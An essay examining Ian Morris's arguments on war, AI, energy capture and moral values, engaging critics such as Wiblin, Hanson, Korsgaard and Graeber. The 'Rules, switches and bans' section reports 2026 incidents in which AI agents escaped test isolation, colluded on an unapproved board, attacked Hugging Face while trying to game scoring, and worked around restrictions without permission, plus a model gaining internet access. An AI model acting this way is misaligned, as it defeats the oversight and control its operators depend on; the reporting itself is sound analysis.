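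His reply doesn't answer most of Wiblin's case. A great imbalance of power explains why the weak don't attack the strong, but not why the strong would spare the weak. Native Americans lost their land to people with better weapons, and data centres and solar farms need land too. The exception is also a large one, because people who distrusted a powerful machine would want to be able to shut it down. Wiblin himself hoped for peace, but because people might give machines preferences like ours or an aversion to violence, or agree to share a universe with plenty of energy. These reasons depend on how people build and treat the machines, not on how strong the machines are.

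Even if Morris is right, humanity has to survive until the machines can keep the peace. The 2014 book predicted that the United States would become less able to police the world, as Britain had before 1914. Morris now sees a race between the habits that restrain war and the growing power of weapons, and those habits have to hold until "a wholly new kind of global enforcer" arrives. The approach of that enforcer could itself make war more likely, because a government that expected its rival's machines to dominate the world would have a reason to attack while it still could.

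### Rules, switches and bans

Morris doubts that people can prevent trouble by building rules into machines, such as Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could not get around them. Events in 2026 partly support his view, though they involved systems far weaker than the ones he had in mind. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, an unwanted trait of the sort that selecting for high scores could produce. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating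 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its Claude models had acted on real websites without permission, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These failures show that particular barriers were weak, but they do not show that no barrier can work.

Morris was wrong, at least so far, to say in 2023 that nobody could "just pull the plug". OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But that system covers only OpenAI's own computers. No one can shut down the models of every company and country, or those that people have already downloaded, and Morris's real argument was about competition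 between many developers.

He makes the same argument about autonomous weapons. If a robot fighter plane decides in nanoseconds and a plane with a human pilot takes milliseconds, the robot wins. Well-behaved countries would be more likely to obey a ban, so they would lose to countries that ignored it. Wiblin suggested that the strongest countries could enforce a ban on weapons that helped weaker ones, as they may have done with chemical and biological weapons. Morris answered that it is often unclear at first whom a new weapon will help, and that weapons spread. Only the United States could originally build nuclear bombs, and now North Korea has them.

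Morris said that nobody he knew of had ever succeeded in limiting the harm from a new technology. Yet he calls the graph of falling nuclear warhead numbers the happiest on Earth, and treaties had a good deal to do with that fall. His own example shows that limits can work for decades when rivals can count each other's weapons. Autonomous weapons are much harder to count, because the same aircraft could fly with or without a human making the decisions, and an inspector might see no difference.

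The United States and China have not yet tested his prediction. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement appeared in no written statement. Its wording might also permit the kind of plane Morris expects to win, one that chooses its own targets after a human has ordered it to take off.

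## Evidence from energy and values: how moral beliefs may change

Morris's account of war depends on rulers who had a practical reason to protect their subjects. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) applies similar reasoning to morality and argues that people come to believe in whatever values help their society capture energy. The book grew out of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values he gave at Princeton in 2012. He had never written about ethics before, and he thinks Princeton invited him because his explanations of history clashed with much of what ethicists were doing.

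Morris sorts societies into three "ideal types", simplified models that no real society matches exactly. Foragers hunt and gather, farmers live off domesticated plants and animals, and fossil-fuel societies burn coal, oil and gas. The legal philosopher John Danaher sets out the differences between them in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The figures below are Gini coefficients, which range from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

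| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Mostly hostile | Accept it as natural | Mostly hostile |
| Economic inequality | Mostly hostile (about 0.25) | Accept it (about 0.48) | Tolerate some (0.25 to 0.35 seems to last best) |
| Male dominance | Accept it, enforce it loosely | Accept it, enforce it strictly | Mostly hostile |
| Violence | Accept it in some disputes | Accept it mainly from rulers | Mostly hostile |

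Foragers move often and carry little, so nobody can accumulate much, and people who dislike a would-be chief can walk away. The !Kung San of the Kalahari mock and shun anyone who tries to give orders. Farmers stay put and need roads, ports and irrigation, and Morris thinks top-down organisation proved the best way to build them. Farming women had nearly seven children on average, compared with a little over four for foragers, and turning grain into bread took a lot of threshing and grinding, so most women spent their adult lives on childcare and housework. Gender roles varied with the work even among farmers, which supports Morris. In parts of Africa with plenty of land and few people, farmers used hoes and women did much of the fieldwork.

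Morris told Wiblin and Harris that energy affects how well each kind of society works but does not determine which kind people have. Someone who tried to run Louis XIV's France in the Kalahari would fail, and more egalitarian groups would do better. Over time people come to see the arrangement that works as the right one. Foragers think fairness means treating everyone the same, while farmers think it means treating people according to their rank. The sense of fairness behind both views may be older than our species, and *Each age gets the inequality it needs* (Morris, 2016) illustrates it with monkeys that demand equal rewards for equal work.

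### Why farmers accepted forced labour

A landowner with large fields needs workers, but farming rarely produces enough surplus to pay wages that would attract free people. Morris sums up the solution, forced labor, as "come and work for me, or I will break your legs."

Suppose a peasant family can grow ten sacks of grain on its own plot, or add nine to the harvest on a large estate. The landowner can't hire them at a profit, because they would want at least ten. But if he can keep them alive on six sacks and pay a guard with one, forcing them to work earns him two. Landowners who did this grew richer than those who didn't, and eventually even Aristotle argued that slavery was natural.

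Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, rejects Morris's claim that slavery was "functionally necessary" in farming societies. He argues that many farmers managed without it, and that if extra workers added so little, landowners should have used fewer of them. The second point doesn't hold, because a worker can add too little to earn a wage and still add more than it costs to coerce him. But Ranalli is right that slavery is fundamentally a relationship of power. In the example, the landowner gains two sacks while total output falls from ten to nine. Forced labour would help the whole society only if its rulers spent the proceeds on something everyone needed, such as a canal or an army.

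The end of slavery is harder for Morris to explain. He argues that factories could afford wages high enough to attract free workers, who then bought what the factories made. But higher output doesn't make coercion unprofitable. If machinery lets the same family produce the equivalent of 40 sacks, and a wage of 15 sacks attracts them, the owner gains 25. He would still gain 33 by forcing them to work, unless unwilling workers produced much less. Demand for cotton from Lancashire's mills at first made slavery grow in the United States, where the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Ending Atlantic slavery took abolitionist campaigns, naval patrols and a civil war, and that much moral and political effort is hard to explain with a theory that puts energy first.

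### Competition, wealth or reflection

Morris concedes that the correlations between energy and values are stronger than his explanation of them. The economist Robin Hanson (2015), in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, accepts that competition shaped the values of foragers and farmers. They were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and there were hundreds or thousands of generations for this to happen. Industrial societies have existed for fewer than a dozen generations, and most of their members are now too rich for an inefficient belief to ruin them.

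Hanson points to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, which suggests that values changed mainly because the same people changed their minds as they grew richer, not because successful nations replaced others. He thinks people's values have always depended on their wealth, and that prosperity is letting them return to something like forager values. Low birth rates are also an odd result if modern values are adaptations. Morris replies that the long-term effects of low fertility aren't known yet, and that rich people with few children might still win by making many copies of their minds. Hanson answers that even if this happened, low fertility would be hard to see as an adaptation for it.

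Wiblin made a similar objection in 2022. He asked what would force Australia to change if it barred women from working and grew poorer, but no one invaded it. Morris replied that people notice which choices succeed and adjust. Copying spreads values faster than conquest does, but it works only if people care more about wealth and power than about what they give up to get them.

Wiblin also suggested that fossil fuels gave people the time to think about right and wrong and the money to act on their conclusions. Morris said this could well be true and was "exactly the same theory" as his own, because energy was still the ultimate cause. But the two theories lead to very different forecasts. If competition made people egalitarian, equality will last only as long as it gives societies an advantage, but if wealth or reflection did, a richer world could stay equal even when hierarchy would be more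 productive. Morris's forecast depends on the first explanation, and he admits that nobody has found a way to test the two against each other.

### What could make democracy lose its advantage

In the 2015 book, Morris considers how transformation or collapse would change values. A post-human age could begin by 2082, perhaps with software copies of everyone's brains (brain emulations), while a collapse would return people to the values of earlier ages. Morris thinks our most cherished values will very probably stop being useful.

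Ranalli, like Pomeranz, sees room for a middle course and thinks a society running on nuclear or renewable power could keep its modern values. This seems right, since a factory that switches from coal to solar power still needs the same workers. He also questions how far energy explains past values. Morris treats trading cities such as Athens and Venice as exceptions that got extra energy through commerce, but he doesn't explain how importing goods such as spices led people to believe in equality. Ranalli suggests that trade itself rewards initiative and requires laws that merchants can trust. If so, forecasters should look more at how people organise their work than at how much energy they use.

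AI could change that organisation a great deal. In 2022 Morris said nobody knew whether democracies would make the best use of the century's new technology, and that many people in China expected authoritarian states to do better with green energy and AI. If they did, other countries might copy China as they once copied Britain, even taking up its football. Democracy has the better record so far, since liberal states outlasted fascist and communist ones, but they did so in an age when governments needed millions of educated and willing workers. If machines did most of the work, democracy would lose that advantage, but it would still let voters remove incompetent rulers without a war.

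Morris also asked whether people should keep making their own decisions once algorithms make better ones. He said Amazon already knows better than he does which books he wants to read, so why not "ask Google to take over our lives?" Wiblin described how this could happen gradually and innocently, if human supervisors came to add mostly mistakes, as the human partners of chess computers did. But choosing a book for one reader is much easier than dividing a budget among people who want different things. An algorithm can predict what each of them wants, but someone still has to decide whose wants count for more.

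Hanson agrees with Morris that the next age will have different values, but for other reasons. Anyone could copy an emulated worker cheaply, so the supply of workers would grow until wages barely covered the cost of running them. These workers would live as close to subsistence as early farmers did. Emulations could also run much faster than brains, so many generations could compete in a short time. Selection would then be strong again, and the values that came with wealth would fade as wealth declined. Hanson's mechanism is clearer than any Morris gives, but it depends on owners being free to make as many copies as they like.

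### Whether a useful value is a right one

Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher in the tradition of Kant, was one of four respondents to Morris in the book. She distinguished the values people actually hold ("positive values") from those they ought to hold ("real moral values"). Morris explains positive values, but someone deciding whether to free a slave needs to know about real moral values, and learning that most farming societies approved of slavery doesn't help with that.

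Korsgaard also saw a problem with the mechanism itself. Values can hold a society together only if people believe they are right. A peasant who thought of obedience as just an efficient way to grow grain would have no reason to obey when nobody was watching. Accepting Morris's theory would make it harder for people to believe in their values. As an alternative, she suggested that ideologies may have distorted real moral values once farming let some people amass property and power, and that science and education may only now be undoing the damage. The table above fits this about as well as it fits Morris's theory, because foragers and modern people are closer to each other in their values than either group is to farmers.

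Morris denies that any age has the correct values. By Ranalli's account, he thinks the Taliban's values are wrong only in the sense that they are out of date. He also borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know their position in it. Morris argues that they would choose equality in a fossil-fuel society but hierarchy in a farming one. Ranalli replies that Morris has confused the society most likely to win with the one a person would want to join. Rome lasted for centuries, but that did not help its slaves. Someone who had to live among ancient farmers might well prefer the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect.

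Korsgaard and Ranalli have the stronger argument. Morris himself doesn't manage to treat values as merely useful. He told Wiblin and Harris that John Stuart Mill and Jeremy Bentham were "dead right" that nobody should force their idea of the truth on others, and also credits that idea with helping industrial society work. If the idea were right only because it worked, he would have to give it up as soon as a dictatorship worked better.

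The classicist Richard Seaford asked whose interests the theory served. Connor Pitetti (2017) recounts in a review for *Ecozon@* that Seaford thought Morris had treated competition and efficiency, the ideals of modern capitalism, as laws of history. Morris compared this criticism to Dorothy's search for the wizard behind the curtain in Oz, and said the wizard was a figment of academics' imaginations. He argued that people learn from experience and use common sense. This argument is too quick, because the landowner and the peasant in the earlier example had very different experiences of forced labour, and the landowner had more say over what counted as common sense.

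Seaford also argued that classical Athens was too important to set aside as an exception. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, complained of "a certain blandness" in Morris's account, which gave no feeling of what life was like. Morris replied to both critics that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires. This is a fair answer to Spence, because a theory covering twenty thousand years can't also convey what life was like in each society. It is less convincing about Athens, where the details bear on whether the theory is true. Pitetti finds a similar problem in Morris's story of a research trip to Kenya. Morris arrived determined not to use underpaid servants, but ended up hiring local women to cook and fetch water. He says he had entered a farming society and taken on its values. Pitetti answers that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel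 economy as England, and that the trip only made that economy's inequalities easier to see.

In her reply, "When the Lights Go Out", the Canadian novelist Margaret Atwood considered what would become of human values after a collapse. She had already explored the subject in fiction. In *Oryx and Crake* (2003), a scientist kills nearly everyone with a virus and leaves behind people he has engineered to live without hierarchy, jealousy or religion. They still want to know who made them, and a human survivor invents stories that they come to treat as sacred. In *MaddAddam* (2013), one of the engineered people learns to write and takes over the storytelling.

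Morris's scheme leaves out how stories can outlast the society that produced them. Atwood's characters suggest this, though a novel isn't evidence. Unlike the first farmers, survivors of a collapse who went back to farming would have heard of elections and the abolition of slavery. Real history offers some support. Buddhism, Confucianism and the religions that grew out of ancient Judaism began among farmers, and billions of people in industrial societies still follow them. Morris thinks rising energy capture helped produce such systems of thought, and he co-wrote a 2015 paper in *Current Biology* to test the idea. He calls the case plausible but not proven. Even if he is right about their origins, the survival of these traditions shows that beliefs don't simply disappear when the economy changes.

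### Sungir, Peru and the freedom to choose

Some foraging and fishing societies don't fit the picture of small, equal bands. At Sungir, east of Moscow, foragers buried some of their dead about 34,000 years ago with mammoth-ivory beads that had taken thousands of hours to carve. On the coast of Peru, people who lived by fishing started building large mounds, the forerunners of the early pyramids, before 3700 BCE.

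The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow used cases like these to tell a different history in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Many of the skeletons in rich Ice Age graves had deformities, which would be strange in a hereditary elite, so Graeber and Wengrow suspect that such people held only temporary or theatrical power. They compare this arrangement to that of the nineteenth-century Cheyenne and Lakota, who lived in small bands without chiefs for most of the year. During the autumn bison hunt, the bands appointed chiefs and a police force that could whip offenders, and dissolved both afterwards. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people have always been able to move away, disobey and remake their societies, and could still do so if they could imagine it.

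Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, accepts nearly all of Graeber and Wengrow's facts but thinks that local abundance explains the exceptions. The rich Ice Age burials come mostly from places that were ideal for ambushing mammoth and reindeer. Foragers who find such a place tend to settle there and keep others out, and some become richer than the rest. Peru's fishing grounds could have had the same effect. Seasonal chiefs also fit his theory, because people accepted orders when a hunt needed coordination and stopped obeying when it was over. He adds that exceptions are rare. Foragers put up one row of posts at Stonehenge, while early farmers built tens of thousands of tombs and enclosures across England. Scheidel (2022), in *Resetting History's Dial?*, likewise finds Graeber and Wengrow too focused on ideas to explain the broad course of history.

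Abundance is a good explanation, but it changes the theory, because it implies that hierarchy depends less on farming or energy per person than on whether a few people can control the supply. Morris would also need to measure abundance separately from the graves and monuments, or any sign of hierarchy could count as proof of a rich site. He has no comparable explanation for early cities with little sign of powerful rulers, such as those of the Indus Valley, and says "we just don't know why" a few places managed without them.

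The two sides also disagree about how long a society's choice can last. Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, once had 15,000 people but was empty by about 1400. Graeber and Wengrow think its people left to escape violent rulers and later built societies designed to stop such rulers from taking power. Morris suspects that large hierarchies would have returned within a few centuries if Europeans had not conquered the region. Both could be right, and a few centuries of freedom would still matter a great deal to the people who lived through them.

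Morris's theory suggests that a society that refused a profitable use of AI, such as replacing elected officials with algorithms, would find it harder to survive competition with societies that accepted it. But he doesn't think history is ever inevitable, and his account implies that the choices of a few people matter more now than they ever have. He says that no individual before John F. Kennedy in 1962 could have changed the balance of development between East and West, and that quite a lot of people can now, because of nuclear weapons.

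People can also change how profitable a choice is. The Royal Navy made the slave trade less profitable by seizing slave ships, and governments could do the same to some uses of AI through taxes, liability or treaties. If the lesson of Sungir is that hierarchy grows where a few people can hold the best hunting ground, the most important decision may be who owns the data centres. Governments would have to make that decision before the owners became too powerful to overrule.
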